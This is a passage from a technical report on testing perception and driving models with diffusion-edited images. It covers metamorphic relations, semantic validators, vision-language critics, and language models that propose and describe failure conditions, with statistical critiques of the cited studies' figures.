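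*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) uses "validity" in yet another sense. Its "validity rate" of 89% is how often a model's results on rendered scenes agreed with its results on the same scenes recreated in a real car (53 image pairs). This measures how well a test result transfers to reality. An image can be a valid test in the sense used in this report and still give a result that doesn't transfer.

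### Metamorphic testing

Testers usually determine the correct output for an edited image by metamorphic testing, in which they change only what should not matter and check that the output stays the same. *DeepTest* applied this method to steering. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced it with examples such as a route finder. Suppose the program reports that the shortest route from c to a in a large network has length 34. If every link works in both directions, the shortest route from a to c must also have length 34, and a different answer reveals a bug.

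*Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing control policies, gives the general form. For a program P and any two inputs x and y,

r_i(x, y) ⇒ r_o(P(x), P(y))

Here r_i is a relation between the inputs and r_o is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. In the route example, r_i says that y swaps the start and the destination of x, and r_o says that the two lengths are equal. For a steering network, r_i could say that y shows the same road as x in different weather, and r_o that the two steering angles differ by no more than a bound ε:

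|P(x) − P(y)| ≤ ε

Unlike swapping two endpoints, using a diffusion model is not guaranteed to give the intended second input, so the tester has to check that r_i holds for every generated image. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) states the general principle that a violated relation reveals a fault only if the relation itself is correct.

Passing doesn't prove much either, because a controller that always steers straight ahead gives the same answer for both images in every pair and never violates the relation. The comparison also doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong. If a human driver or a simulator provides the correct angle for the original frame, it's better to compare the output on the edited frame with that angle.

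A closed-loop test usually requires the car to stay in its lane, but the steering angles don't have to match at every step. The edited image still has to show the same road as the simulator, because the car moves along the simulator's road while the controller sees the edited one. If the edit adds a bend, a controller that follows it correctly will drive the car off the simulator's road.

### Snow, fog and traffic lights

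Whether an edit preserves the correct output depends on the kind of output the system under test produces. DILLEMA treats snow as leaving the correct output unchanged for segmentation, which classifies every pixel. A snow-covered road is still a road and the cars haven't moved, although a labeller might disagree about a kerb hidden by the snow.

Snow can completely change what a controller should do. A car with speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s this is about 29 metres on a dry road with μ = 0.7, and about 102 metres on snow with μ = 0.2. In a bend of radius r, the car slides if it goes faster than √(μgr). For a radius of 150 metres, that limit is about 32 m/s on the dry road and 17 m/s on the snow. At 20 m/s on the snowy bend, no steering angle is correct, because the car should have slowed down earlier.

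Zhang and colleagues nevertheless applied the same-angle rule to snow and rain. Their loosest bound was 40 degrees, and a difference that large is hard to attribute to careful driving on a slippery road. A tighter bound would be harder to defend, because careful driving could explain a smaller difference.

Baresi and colleagues excluded snow and rain from their generated conditions because lower friction might require a different steering angle. But they kept "winter" and used it as one of nine conditions in driving tests. A generator trained on captioned photographs may well produce snow when prompted with "winter", so removing the word "snow" doesn't keep snow out of the images. Inpainting would leave snow only beside the protected road, but instruction editing could turn the road itself white. Their automatic check would not catch this, since it compares only the shape of the road.

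If the test is supposed to show how a car drives in winter, "winter" has to be excluded for the same reason as snow, unless someone removes the images with snow on the road. If it is only supposed to show whether the network can find the lane in a wintry scene, both conditions can stay, because the simulator's physics doesn't change with the picture. The car always has the grip of the original road, so the original steering remains correct. The second purpose fits the experiment better, because Baresi and colleagues say they don't consider friction, and their baseline conditions included the simulator's own snow and rain. A lane departure under "winter" is then evidence about the network's vision but not about grip.

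"Foggy" also stayed on the list of 52 conditions. Fog needn't change the friction, but it limits how far a driver can see. At 20 m/s, with one second to react, a car on a dry road needs about 49 metres to stop. If the fog hides everything beyond 40 metres, that speed is too high even though the lane hasn't moved. An image of that road could be a valid test for a network that outputs only a steering angle, but the recorded speed would be the wrong answer for one that also controls the throttle.

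Suppose a pedestrian stands 60 metres away in the original frame and the generated fog covers her completely. The label file still contains her box, so the detector is marked as missing her if it reports no pedestrian. But neither a detector nor a person could find her from the edited image alone. The image isn't a valid test of detection by Riccio and Tonella's standard, because nobody could confidently assign that label. It could still be a valid test of the whole vehicle if the requirement is that the car slows down when visibility is too low.

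Changing the lighting in a scene can also change the correct driving action. An image editor that gives a street warmer colors for "sunset" may turn a green traffic light amber, or dim a red one until nobody can tell whether it's lit. This doesn't matter for a controller that only keeps the car in its lane, but for one that must obey signals, the correct output has changed or become unknown, even though every outline in the image is still in its place.

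### How the semantic validator works

To catch edits that change the road, Baresi and colleagues use a semantic validator, which automatically checks the image content that determines the controller's correct output. U-Net, a segmentation network, marks the road pixels in the original and edited images. The validator compares the two masks and computes a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means a perfect match. It accepts the edit if the score is at least 0.9. Otherwise it discards the image, and the generator tries again.

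The score is called OC-TSS, for One Class – Targeted Semantic Segmentation. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) developed it in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, where they used GANs to make simulator images look real and tested which measures of image quality correlated with a driving network's errors. In their version a higher score meant a bigger difference, and Baresi and colleagues turned it into a similarity. For DAVE-2's steering error, the correlation with OC-TSS was between 0.31 and 0.44 across six versions of the GANs. Squaring these figures shows that the score accounted for about 10 to 19% of the variation in the error. The plain squared difference between pixels did about as well on images from one type of GAN (0.34 to 0.45), but its correlation fell to between 0.07 and 0.12 on the other. OC-TSS was therefore more dependable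 than the pixel measure, but still a weak guide to how the network would behave. The lane-keeping data were also limited to 197 pairs of images from a small model car on an 11-metre indoor track.

It is more important for a validator to tell one road from another than to predict the steering error. Baresi and colleagues set the threshold using 150 simulator images sorted by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns. They wanted images from the same group to count as similar and images from different groups to count as different, and they chose 0.9 after looking at a sample of the images it accepted. With this threshold, the validator should catch a left turn that has become a right turn. It is less certain to catch a gentle left turn that has become a sharp one, because both belong to the same group even though their correct steering angles differ.

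How much two masks can differ at a score of 0.9 also depends on how the program compares them. The simulator's images have 160 × 320 = 51,200 pixels. If the score were the share of pixels that match, 5,120 pixels could differ, about a third of a 15,000-pixel road. If it were the IoU (overlap divided by combined area), two roads of equal size would have to share about 95% of their pixels. The two measures differ even more for small objects. If a 250-pixel traffic light disappeared from a 600 × 800 image, 99.95% of the masks' pixels would still match, but the IoU for the light would be zero.

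Small objects became relevant when Baresi and colleagues moved to CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator with city traffic. There they also compared pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, and accepted an image only if every class reached 0.9. This check can catch a missing traffic light, but not one that has changed from red to green, because its mask stays the same. Their driving tests later counted red-light violations, which depend on the light's colour.

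The validator does not check whether the image shows the requested condition. If the generator returned the original frame unchanged, the road would match perfectly and the score would be 1. The validator can also make mistakes because it is itself a vision system. If a dust storm makes the road hard to see, both the U-Net and the controller may fail to recognize it. The validator would then reject a valid image that reveals a controller failure, which is the kind of image the tester needs.

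### Comparing the validator with people

Baresi and colleagues tested the validator by showing people pairs of images, an original and its edit, and asking whether the road had the same shape and direction of turn in both. They used 108 pairs. For each of their three editing methods, 18 pairs had passed the validator and 18 had failed. They counted a pair as decided when at least two thirds of participants agreed, which happened for 87 pairs.

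| | People: same road | People: different road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Total | 64 | 23 | 87 |

The paper's headline false-positive rate of 3% is 3 out of all 87 decided pairs, including 36 that the validator rejected and that would not be used to test a controller. For a tester using the accepted images, the relevant rate is 3 of 51, or about 6%. This figure is imprecise because there were so few errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. The validator accepted 3 of the 23 pairs (13%) in which people saw a different road and rejected 16 of the 64 (25%) in which they saw the same road.

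The study contained 54 accepted and 54 rejected pairs, so 3 accepted pairs and 18 rejected ones were excluded for lack of agreement. If those 3 accepted pairs had all shown a different road, 6 of the 54 accepted images (11%) would have been wrong.

Because half of the pairs came from each side of the threshold, the 3% and the 13% depend on how many rejected pairs the team chose to show. The 6% does not, since it is a rate among accepted images. In normal use, the validator rejected about 48% of the images from instruction editing, 12% of those from inpainting with refinement, and under 1% of those from plain inpainting. Suppose that 3 in 51 accepted images and 20 in 36 rejected ones are wrong whatever the method. Out of 1,000 images from instruction editing, the validator would accept about 31 wrong images and reject 267, so it would miss roughly 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 from inpainting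 with refinement, it would accept about 52 wrong images and reject 67, so it would miss about 44%.

The error rates probably do differ between the methods, however. Plain inpainting keeps the original road pixels, so nearly all of its images should pass, and any rejections may be mistakes by the U-Net. The study included 18 rejected images from this method, which could account for many of the 16 cases in which the validator rejected a road that people considered unchanged. If so, the validator's rejections were more accurate for the other two methods than the pooled figures suggest.

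Even if only 6% of accepted images are wrong, they will make up a larger share of the failures. Suppose a single-image test has 1,000 accepted images, of which 60 show a different road. If the controller gives a wrong angle on 5% of the 940 valid images and appears to do so on 90% of the other 60, the test will report 47 real errors and 54 false ones. The same selection effect spoiled so many of Maryam and colleagues' teddy bears. It would be sensible for a tester to look through the failures by hand, even if the validator has already checked every image.

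### Realism ratings

In a second survey, Baresi and colleagues asked people to rate the realism of individual images from 1 to 5. They used 18 images from each editing method, all of which had passed the validator, plus 18 simulator images and 18 real driving photographs. Participants rated instruction editing the least realistic of the three methods, with a medium-sized difference from the other two. They rated inpainting with refinement slightly more realistic than plain inpainting (p = 0.02, effect size 0.17).

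The validator had accepted all of these edits, so the ratings show that images can pass the same validity check and still differ in realism. The least realistic method also exposed the most failures in the driving tests, and Baresi and colleagues suggest that its lack of realism may have misled the controllers. Those failures can be valid test results, but their validity doesn't establish how likely they are to occur on a real road.

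Some automatic validity checks measure how familiar an image is. Riccio and Tonella examined two validators that use an autoencoder trained on the classifier's own training data and reject images that it reconstructs badly. Overall, the validators' verdicts matched people's 78% of the time, with mistakes in both directions. They rejected almost all of a set of black-and-white house numbers, although people considered 61% of the set valid. They also accepted ImageNet-style pictures that people saw as incoherent patches, because the autoencoder had learned to rebuild almost any texture. Rejecting unfamiliar images is a bad fit for this kind of testing in any case. An image of a dust storm, for example, is useful because the controller was trained on few like it.

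### A vision-language model as critic

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can check things that a road mask leaves out. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses one as a critic in RoboART, a system that predicts how a robot arm will perform under changed conditions. An editing model follows a text instruction to produce four versions of each camera image. The critic, Gemini Pro 1.5, receives the original, the four edits and the instruction, and has to reason about whether any of the edits carries out the instruction accurately. If so, it picks the best one. Otherwise, RoboART discards the image.

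The critic therefore checks whether the requested condition is present, which OC-TSS doesn't. It can also check that the rest of the scene is intact if the instruction asks for this. When Majumdar and colleagues added a trash can to the robot's table, their prompt said that it must not modify or cover any of the objects on the mat. A tester could also ask a VLM whether a traffic light is still red. But a written instruction like this doesn't set a numerical limit on how much the scene may change. A critic might overlook a lane marking that has moved by a few pixels, which a comparison of masks could detect, so the two checks would work well together.

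Generating four edits makes it more likely that at least one is good. If each edit has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four are wrong only about 6% of the time. But when all four are wrong, a critic that approves one bad edit in ten will approve at least one of them about 34% of the time.

The edits aren't independent, because they come from the same model and the same prompt. Majumdar and colleagues note that their lighting edits don't change the shadows of objects as real lighting would. If all four versions have this flaw, choosing the best of them can't remove it. Whether such an image shows the condition depends partly on how the condition is defined, since the image shows blue light but not all the effects of a blue lamp on the scene. A controller sensitive to shadows might react differently to the real lamp. The model also edits the overhead and wrist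 camera images separately, so the two can show a trash can with different shapes, and a critic that checks one view at a time can't detect this.

For some of the robot's conditions, the correct motion should change. Raising the table moves the objects relative to the overhead camera, so the arm has to reach somewhere else. This isn't a problem for RoboART because it estimates a success rate and never compares the arm's motion with a recorded answer. The definition of success must stay the same, however, and the task must still be possible. If an edit hid the target object behind the trash can, the task would be impossible and the critic would have to reject the edit.

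The critic's reliability needs to be measured separately from the rest of the system. RoboART's trials on a real robot check its final predictions, where a bad edit is hard to distinguish from an error in the prediction step. A study like Baresi and colleagues' would work here too, with people judging random samples of the edits the critic approved and those it rejected. The results should be reported separately for each condition, because a critic that reliably detects a missing trash can may still accept every lighting edit with the wrong shadows.

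## Language models that propose and describe failure conditions

A critic only judges edits that someone has already requested. A tester also has to decide which conditions to request and, after the test, work out what the failed images have in common. Language models can help with both tasks. A useless proposal from the model wastes some computing time, but a wrong description of the failures can lead engineers to collect thousands of photographs of the wrong thing.

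### Changing one aspect of a caption

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) proposes failure conditions for image classifiers by describing an image in words, changing a few of the words and editing the image to match. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the photograph in at least 20 words. LLaMA-7B, a small language model trained on about 600 example edits from GPT-3.5, then changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, an object, the background, an adjective or the kind of picture (for example, from photograph to sculpture). A filter removes edits that come too close to the correct label, so a picture labelled "dog" can't turn into a cat.

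Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph using Prompt-to-Prompt, the method that kept the two images in each InstructPix2Pix training pair similar. Prompt-to-Prompt works on images that the generator made itself, so LANCE must first find starting noise and internal settings from which the generator reproduces the photograph. The final score is the classifier's accuracy on the edited images minus its accuracy on the originals.

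Prabhu and colleagues tested four classifiers on 15 ImageNet classes for which such models often rely on the object's surroundings. The table gives top-1 accuracy as a percentage.

| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed, caption unchanged | Random word changed | One aspect changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNext | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
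| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

As a control, the reconstructed images went through the same generator with the original caption. Accuracy hardly changed, so passing images through the generator does little harm by itself. However, the control changes an image much less than an edit does, and it doesn't show whether an edit removed the labelled object. In a survey with 15 people and 50 edited images, the original label was still plausible for 95%. If the other 5% all turned from right to wrong answers, accuracy would fall by 5 points. That is most of ResNet-50's 5.9-point drop and more than ConvNext's 4.2-point drop, but CLIP's 8-point drop is harder to explain this way.

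LANCE is more informative about individual changes than about the overall drop. Background changes affected the classifiers' confidence most. When an edit replaced the huskies in front of a dog sled with schnauzers, ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled, which suggests that it had partly relied on the dogs' breed.

### DILLEMA, step by step

LANCE needed a language model trained on example edits. DILLEMA, by Baresi and colleagues, uses a language model without this training and tells it what the system under test is supposed to do. The example below applies DILLEMA's five steps to a street scene from the paper, with semantic segmentation as the task.

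| Step | What the model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the image | The image | "a gray car driving down a foggy street" |
| 2. Find what may change | The task, the caption, and the question of which elements can change without affecting the correct answer | "gray car", "foggy" |
| 3. Find alternatives | The task, the caption and the two keywords | "red car"; "rainy" or "snowy" |
| 4. Rewrite the caption | The task, the caption and the alternatives | "A red car driving down a snowy street" |
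| 5. Generate the image | The new caption and a control image taken from the original | A red car in the same place on a snowy street |

BLIP-2 carries out step 1, the language model LLaMA-2 13B carries out steps 2 to 4, and ControlNet carries out step 5 using an edge map. In step 4, the language model rewrites the whole sentence because swapping single words can produce contradictions. For example, replacing "tundra" with "desert" in a caption that also mentions snow results in a snow-covered desert. The tester can apply one alternative at a time for a small change, or several at once for a large one.

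The language model receives the caption but not the image. If the caption leaves out a pedestrian on the pavement, the model can't list her among the things to keep, and the new caption won't mention her. Only the edge map contains her outline, which the generator could turn into a post. The answer in step 2 also depends on the task, so "snowy" is acceptable here but not for a controller that has to account for grip.

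### What DILLEMA's error rates mean

Baresi and colleagues took 25 images from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet1K, a collection of photographs, and generated five versions of each image, 125,000 in total. On average, three ResNet classifiers misclassified 3.1% of the original test images and 47.0% of the generated ones.

The ratio is high largely because the first rate is so low. For ResNet-50, the two rates are 2.55% and 45.47%, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet usually gets about a quarter of test images wrong. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) reports 76% accuracy for its ResNet-50, and 45% is only about twice the corresponding error rate of 24%. The 2.55% rate may be lower because the original images in the DILLEMA comparison were easier, or because the team counted errors differently.

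The validity figures are also inconsistent. In a random sample of 300 generated images, people found only one that had lost its label, which gives the paper's figure of 99.7%. In a second sample of 100 images that ResNet-18 had misclassified, they judged 82.7% valid. ResNet-18 misclassified 53% of all generated images. If 17% of those were invalid, at least 9% of all the images would be invalid, and the first sample should have contained about 28 of them. The study used two types of question, so the surveys may have measured different things. The lower figure is the better one for a tester to use because it concerns the failures. Baresi and colleagues also apply it, which reduces the 47.0% to 38.9%.

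It is also unclear how many errors come from the new conditions and how many from redrawing the image. For a third of the photographs, all five versions led to errors, and for a quarter, none did. When every version fails, the most likely cause is something they share, such as a detail missing from the edge map. Regenerating each photograph with its original caption, as LANCE did, would measure how many errors redrawing causes. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar features of synthetic images could cause some errors, but argue that people still recognise the objects. That makes the images fair tests, but it doesn't show that the blue feathers confused the classifier.

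For driving, the team used SHIFT, a set of simulated street scenes in which every pixel has a label. They trained DeepLabV3, a segmentation network, on SHIFT and generated 10,000 test images. People checked a sample of 100 images for three kinds of content.

| Class | Correct on original images | Correct on generated images | People: content preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 99% | 90% | 98.9% of 93 images |
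| Vehicle | 97% | 87% | 100% of 24 images |
| Pedestrian | | 34 points lower than on the originals | 84.6% of 13 images |
| Sidewalk | 97% | 38% | Not checked |

The results for roads and vehicles are the most convincing, because nearly all of that content survived. They also show that the change from simulator graphics to diffusion images didn't completely ruin the network's performance. The pedestrian result is less certain. Pedestrians disappeared from two of the 13 images, and with so few images, the true share that keep them could be from about 58% to 96%. At the measured rate, up to 15 points of the 34-point fall could come from people who were no longer in the picture. The largest fall was for sidewalks, which nobody checked. An edge map doesn't specify materials, so the generator may have replaced sidewalks with grass or road.

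Retraining gives some independent support. After the team added generated images to the training data, the network's IoU, averaged over classes, rose from 72.5% to 80.3% on generated images and from 85.3% to 88.8% on the original SHIFT test set. Familiarity with the generator's style could explain part of the gain on generated images, but not the gain on the original images, which don't have that style. However, more training data of any kind might also have improved the SHIFT result.

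### Which hazards a language model suggests

A language model can also suggest conditions without a caption. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, which prompts GPT-3 with questions such as what conditions would make a stop sign hard to see. The tool finds matching photographs in a collection of five billion web images, and a person labels some of them as passes or failures. Suggestions that led to many failures go into the next prompt as examples, so later suggestions resemble them. In a study, 40 participants found nearly twice as many failures with this feedback as without it. For example, they found that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

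A language model probably favours the hazards that people write about most. Fog, snow and darkness come up in almost any text about dangerous driving, but a strip of fresh tar that looks like a lane line rarely does. The evidence for this bias is indirect. Baresi and colleagues warn that their language model might keep choosing the same alternatives, such as red for vehicles. Wiles and colleagues report a similar problem in image generators. About 9% of their generated crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 in nature. Their automatic search found that a classifier mistook Persian cats for snow leopards more often against a green background. Images of cats walking in snow caused the same mistake five times as often, but the search missed them because the generator seldom put a cat in snow unless the prompt mentioned snow.

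A list of ODD conditions can reveal such gaps. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) lists 232 conditions, partly drawn from an ISO standard. Only 12 concern weather, while 55 concern road markings and 42 are circumstances such as hard-to-read signs. A tester could ask a language model for several ideas under every heading instead of asking for "dangerous conditions" in general. The model's suggestions are most useful for combinations missing from the list, such as low sun on a wet road with worn markings.

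Researchers have only recently begun to use language models to propose and describe failure conditions for lane-keeping. According to *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (2026), most language-model methods deal with faults in a vehicle's behaviour or other systems, while tests of perception still rely on predefined visual changes. The paper aims to combine fault descriptions from a language model with images from a diffusion model.

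### Comparing failed and passed images

Suppose a lane-keeping controller fails on 40 of 1,000 generated frames. If a captioning model describes those 40 frames, most captions will mention a road, some trees and perhaps a car. Most captions of the other 960 frames will too, so comparing the two groups is more informative than reading the failure captions alone.

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, built VisDiff to describe how two groups of images differ. It draws 20 images from each group, captions them with BLIP-2 and asks GPT-4 what is more often true of the first group's images. It repeats this with other samples to collect more descriptions. CLIP then scores how well each description matches every image in both groups. VisDiff ranks the descriptions by the probability that a random image from the first group scores higher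 than a random one from the second. This probability is 0.5 for a description that doesn't distinguish the groups and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. VisDiff removes descriptions whose average scores don't differ significantly between the groups at the 5% level.

To test VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues assembled 187 pairs of image sets with a known difference. On the hardest 50, such as people doing yoga in the mountains versus people meditating there, VisDiff's first description scored 61% and the best of its first five scored 80%, with half marks for partial matches. A tester should therefore read several descriptions. When GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, was given all 40 pictures in a single grid, its first answer scored 57%. The team thinks it lost visual detail because each picture was small.

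Captions also lose detail. For example, "a wet street at night" may be accurate but omit the reflection that hid the lane line. CLIP then ranks the proposed descriptions, but it can't recover a cause that no caption mentioned.

VLMs can describe what went wrong in a single robot attempt. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (*Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, 2025) collected 5,202 real robot trajectories and 58,128 questions and answers about them, partly because most existing failure data came from simulation. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (*Guardian*, 2025) altered successful trajectories to create failures and trained a VLM to detect them. A robot's control policy succeeded more often, both in simulation and on real hardware, when it used this model to check its plans and actions.

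An explanation such as "the gripper closed too early" describes the error but not the condition that led to it. It can still help with the comparison, because a tester can use it to separate early closings from collisions with the bin. Each group is then more likely to have a single cause, which makes a difference in lighting or background easier to find.

### Testing the description on fresh images

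A description of past failures is only a hypothesis, because a language model can nearly always find something that 40 images have in common. If it names a real weakness, new images that fit it should also fail more often than usual. For a classifier f, a correct label y and a description z, Wiles and colleagues write the requirement as

P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y)

The left side is the error rate on images of y that fit the description, and the right side is the error rate on all images of y. Their method generates many pictures of, for example, a fly, collects the ones that the classifier gets wrong, and captions them in short sentences. It then generates new pictures from each sentence to see which one leads to errors, and removes adjectives to see whether a shorter version works as well. It shortened a caption that mentioned a blurred background and a yellow flower to "it is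 on a flower".

The classifier misclassified 0.48% of ordinary generated flies and 4.11% of flies on flowers. It mistook 0.0014% of the ordinary flies for bees, compared with 0.72% of the flies on flowers, a rate about 500 times as high. The ratio looks dramatic because the first rate is tiny, and the absolute rates are a better guide to how often the problem would occur.

Wiles and colleagues also tested the classifier on real photographs from Google Image Search, 30 for each query. It mistook two of the flies on flowers for bees, but none of the ordinary flies. It also mistook four of the crayfish in nets for chain-link fences, but none of the ordinary crayfish. They conclude that the failures extend to real photographs. Both differences are in the expected direction, but with samples this small, Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.49 and 0.11, so chance could explain either result.

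Gao and colleagues ran a larger check on AdaVision with real photographs. They compared it with Domino, which automatically groups a classifier's errors and captions each group. Two versions of Domino produced 30 descriptions each, and 62% of one version's descriptions and 33% of the other's were nonsensical or didn't mention the object in question. The researchers retrieved new photographs matching the remaining descriptions. A large classifier, ViT-H/14, failed on 8.6% and 7.3% of these, compared with 11.5% of ImageNet's test images, so many of the automatic descriptions hadn't identified a weakness. The classifier failed on 28.5% of new photographs matching AdaVision's descriptions, which people had refined during testing.

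The same check for a lane-keeping controller might look like this. A language model proposes "a street at night" as the common feature of the failures. The tester generates 100 new frames with that description and 100 without it, and the controller fails on 20 and 5 of them. The difference is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.046

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 6 to 24 points. The night frames are very probably harder for the controller, but the data don't settle whether they are slightly or much harder.

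This calculation assumes that the frames are independent. If the 100 night frames are ten versions each of ten streets, the controller may fail on all ten versions of a street with an awkward bend. If results for versions of the same street have a correlation of 0.5 in both groups, the standard error more than doubles and the interval runs from about −6 to 36 points. Using 100 different streets is better. The tester can also edit each street both ways and compare the pairs, which removes much of the variation between streets.

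Testing many conditions also makes false alarms likely. If none of 52 conditions affects the controller, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of showing a difference, so on average 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 conditions will seem to matter. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, if the tests are independent. A language model makes this worse because it can supply another 50 conditions in seconds.

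The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests and requires a p-value below about 0.001. The night result above, with a p-value of about 0.0013, would just miss this limit. A less wasteful method treats the first round as a search. If three conditions stand out, the tester generates fresh images for only those three and tests each against a limit of 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. The tester can't reuse the first-round images in these tests because they were used to choose the three conditions.

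### When the description names the wrong cause

A description can fit a group of failures without identifying their cause. One of Domino's groups consisted of pictures fitting the caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new photographs fitting that caption. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people interpret groups of errors, also found that a model didn't necessarily do badly on all images matching a description, even when the description fitted most images in the group. Different people formed different hypotheses from the same group, so a single fluent explanation from a language model doesn't deserve much confidence.

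Fresh images expose a description that has nothing to do with the failures, but they don't expose one that merely tends to accompany the cause. Suppose the generator usually paints wet roads when the prompt asks for night. The controller then fails more often under "a street at night" even if darkness doesn't bother it. To find out, the tester has to vary the two separately. With 100 frames for each combination, the failures might come out like this:

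| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 5 | 19 |
| Night | 6 | 20 |

In this invented example the wet road causes nearly all the additional failures, and new training data from dry nights would do little good.

LANCE changes only one aspect of the caption for this reason, but the image may change in other ways. When an edit turned "woman" into "lifeguard", the generator also altered the person's apparent gender and added muscles. The same problem occurs in driving scenes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses image edits to study a network that plans a car's path. One failed edit added a stop sign in an odd place, but also warped the scene and deleted parked cars. If the planned path had changed, nobody could have attributed the change to the sign. Other edits were obvious but left the path unchanged, so what looks important to a person or a language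 model may not matter to the controller.

Some causes are hard to put into words. Wiles and colleagues show a picture of a crayfish that the classifier misclassified as a chain-link fence. The reason is obvious from the picture, but the caption listed only the animal's colour, antennae and position. New images made from that caption wouldn't reproduce the error, so the method would discard a real weakness. A tester should therefore keep the original failures, even when no description of them passes the check.

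### How well VLMs recognise driving hazards

A VLM that captions frames or looks for a common feature has to detect the hazard first. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, gave GPT-4o scenes from the CARLA simulator and asked whether they contained anything abnormal. It detected 62% of the scenes with out-of-place objects, such as an elephant or a robot on the road. It did much worse when familiar things appeared in the wrong context, detecting 30% of the traffic lights carried on trucks and 12% of the stop signs on billboards. Overall, it found 33% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 3% of normal scenes. The simulated images and the small number of examples in the prompt may have hurt its performance. But traffic lights on trucks and stop signs on billboards have both confused real Teslas, so a tester would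 want a description to mention them.

Errors at this rate can hide a real pattern. Suppose an unusual object appears in 20% of the failed frames and 5% of the passed ones. A VLM that detects 33% of such objects and raises false alarms on 3% of other frames would report the object in about 9% of the failed frames and 4.5% of the passed ones. The measured difference would be 4.5 points instead of the true 15. With 100 frames in each group, the interval for that difference would run from about −2 to 11 points, and the tester would probably discard the right explanation.

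Ünal and colleagues tested four more recent or specialised configurations on naming the main condition in photographs of their 232 ODD conditions, with ten photographs of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 73% of the images, GPT-4o for 72%, Llama 4 Maverick for 67% and Molmo-72B for 45%. The team had chosen pictures that showed each condition clearly, mostly in daylight, so results on dark or heavily edited frames could be worse. On Mapillary Vistas, a street photograph dataset with broader and more common categories, all four models found more than 90% of the objects. The rare and subtle conditions were the difficult ones, and testers also have the fewest photographs of them.

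The prompt had a large effect on the score. GPT-4o scored 40% when given a plain list of all 232 conditions, and 73% when given separate prompts for signs, markings, scenery, weather and other circumstances, with instructions to reason through the evidence. Asking the model to reconsider its answers lowered the score to 36%, and asking it to identify the type of road first lowered it to 22%. Ünal and colleagues attribute both drops to early mistakes that carry over into later answers. DILLEMA's chain of caption, keywords and alternatives has the same weakness. Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a system that decides on its own, in the car, whether conditions are safe, but useful for offline work with human supervision, which includes describing test failures.

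VLMs can also give plausible answers about hazards they weren't shown. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that models often made confident driving recommendations when given no image, and tended to treat a negated question as if it were the positive one. When describing failures, such a model might attribute them to glare because glare is a common explanation for accidents. A tester can check for this by repeating the request with blank images or with the failed and passed frames shuffled together. If the model's answer is still glare, the explanation didn't come from the failures.

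When a vision-language model misses a hazard, the remedy depends on where the information was lost. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) distinguishes between models whose internal representation doesn't contain the visual information in an accessible form and models that have it but fail to connect it with the right words. In the first case, the tester needs a better vision model, a closer crop of the image or a person to look at the frames. In the second, clearer questions may help.

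## Directing generation toward perception failures

A tester with a list of conditions still has to decide how to divide a limited number of images among them. Failures may occur mainly in a few combinations that ordinary sampling rarely produces, such as one colour of car against one background. The four main ways to allocate the images differ in how much the tested model's outputs influence what is generated.

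| Method | What varies | Feedback from the tested model | Needs the model's gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Starting noise, sometimes random words | None | No |
| Systematic combinations | Values of chosen attributes, such as colour and weather | None, or the failures from the previous round | No |
| Guidance during denoising | The noise at each denoising step | The gradient of the model's loss at each step | Yes |
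| Optimisation per image | The generator's internal code or added weights, for one image | The prediction on each finished image | Depends on the search method |

The gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the model's loss, a measure of its error. Calculating it requires access to the model's weights, so a tester who can only send images to a commercial detector has to use methods that don't need the gradient.

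### Random prompts and combinations

Random prompts are easy to produce, and they give a fair estimate of how often the model fails on the images the generator usually produces. They are inefficient when failures are rare. Wiles and colleagues' classifier misclassified 0.48% of ordinary generated images of flies, so collecting ten errors would take about 2,000 images.

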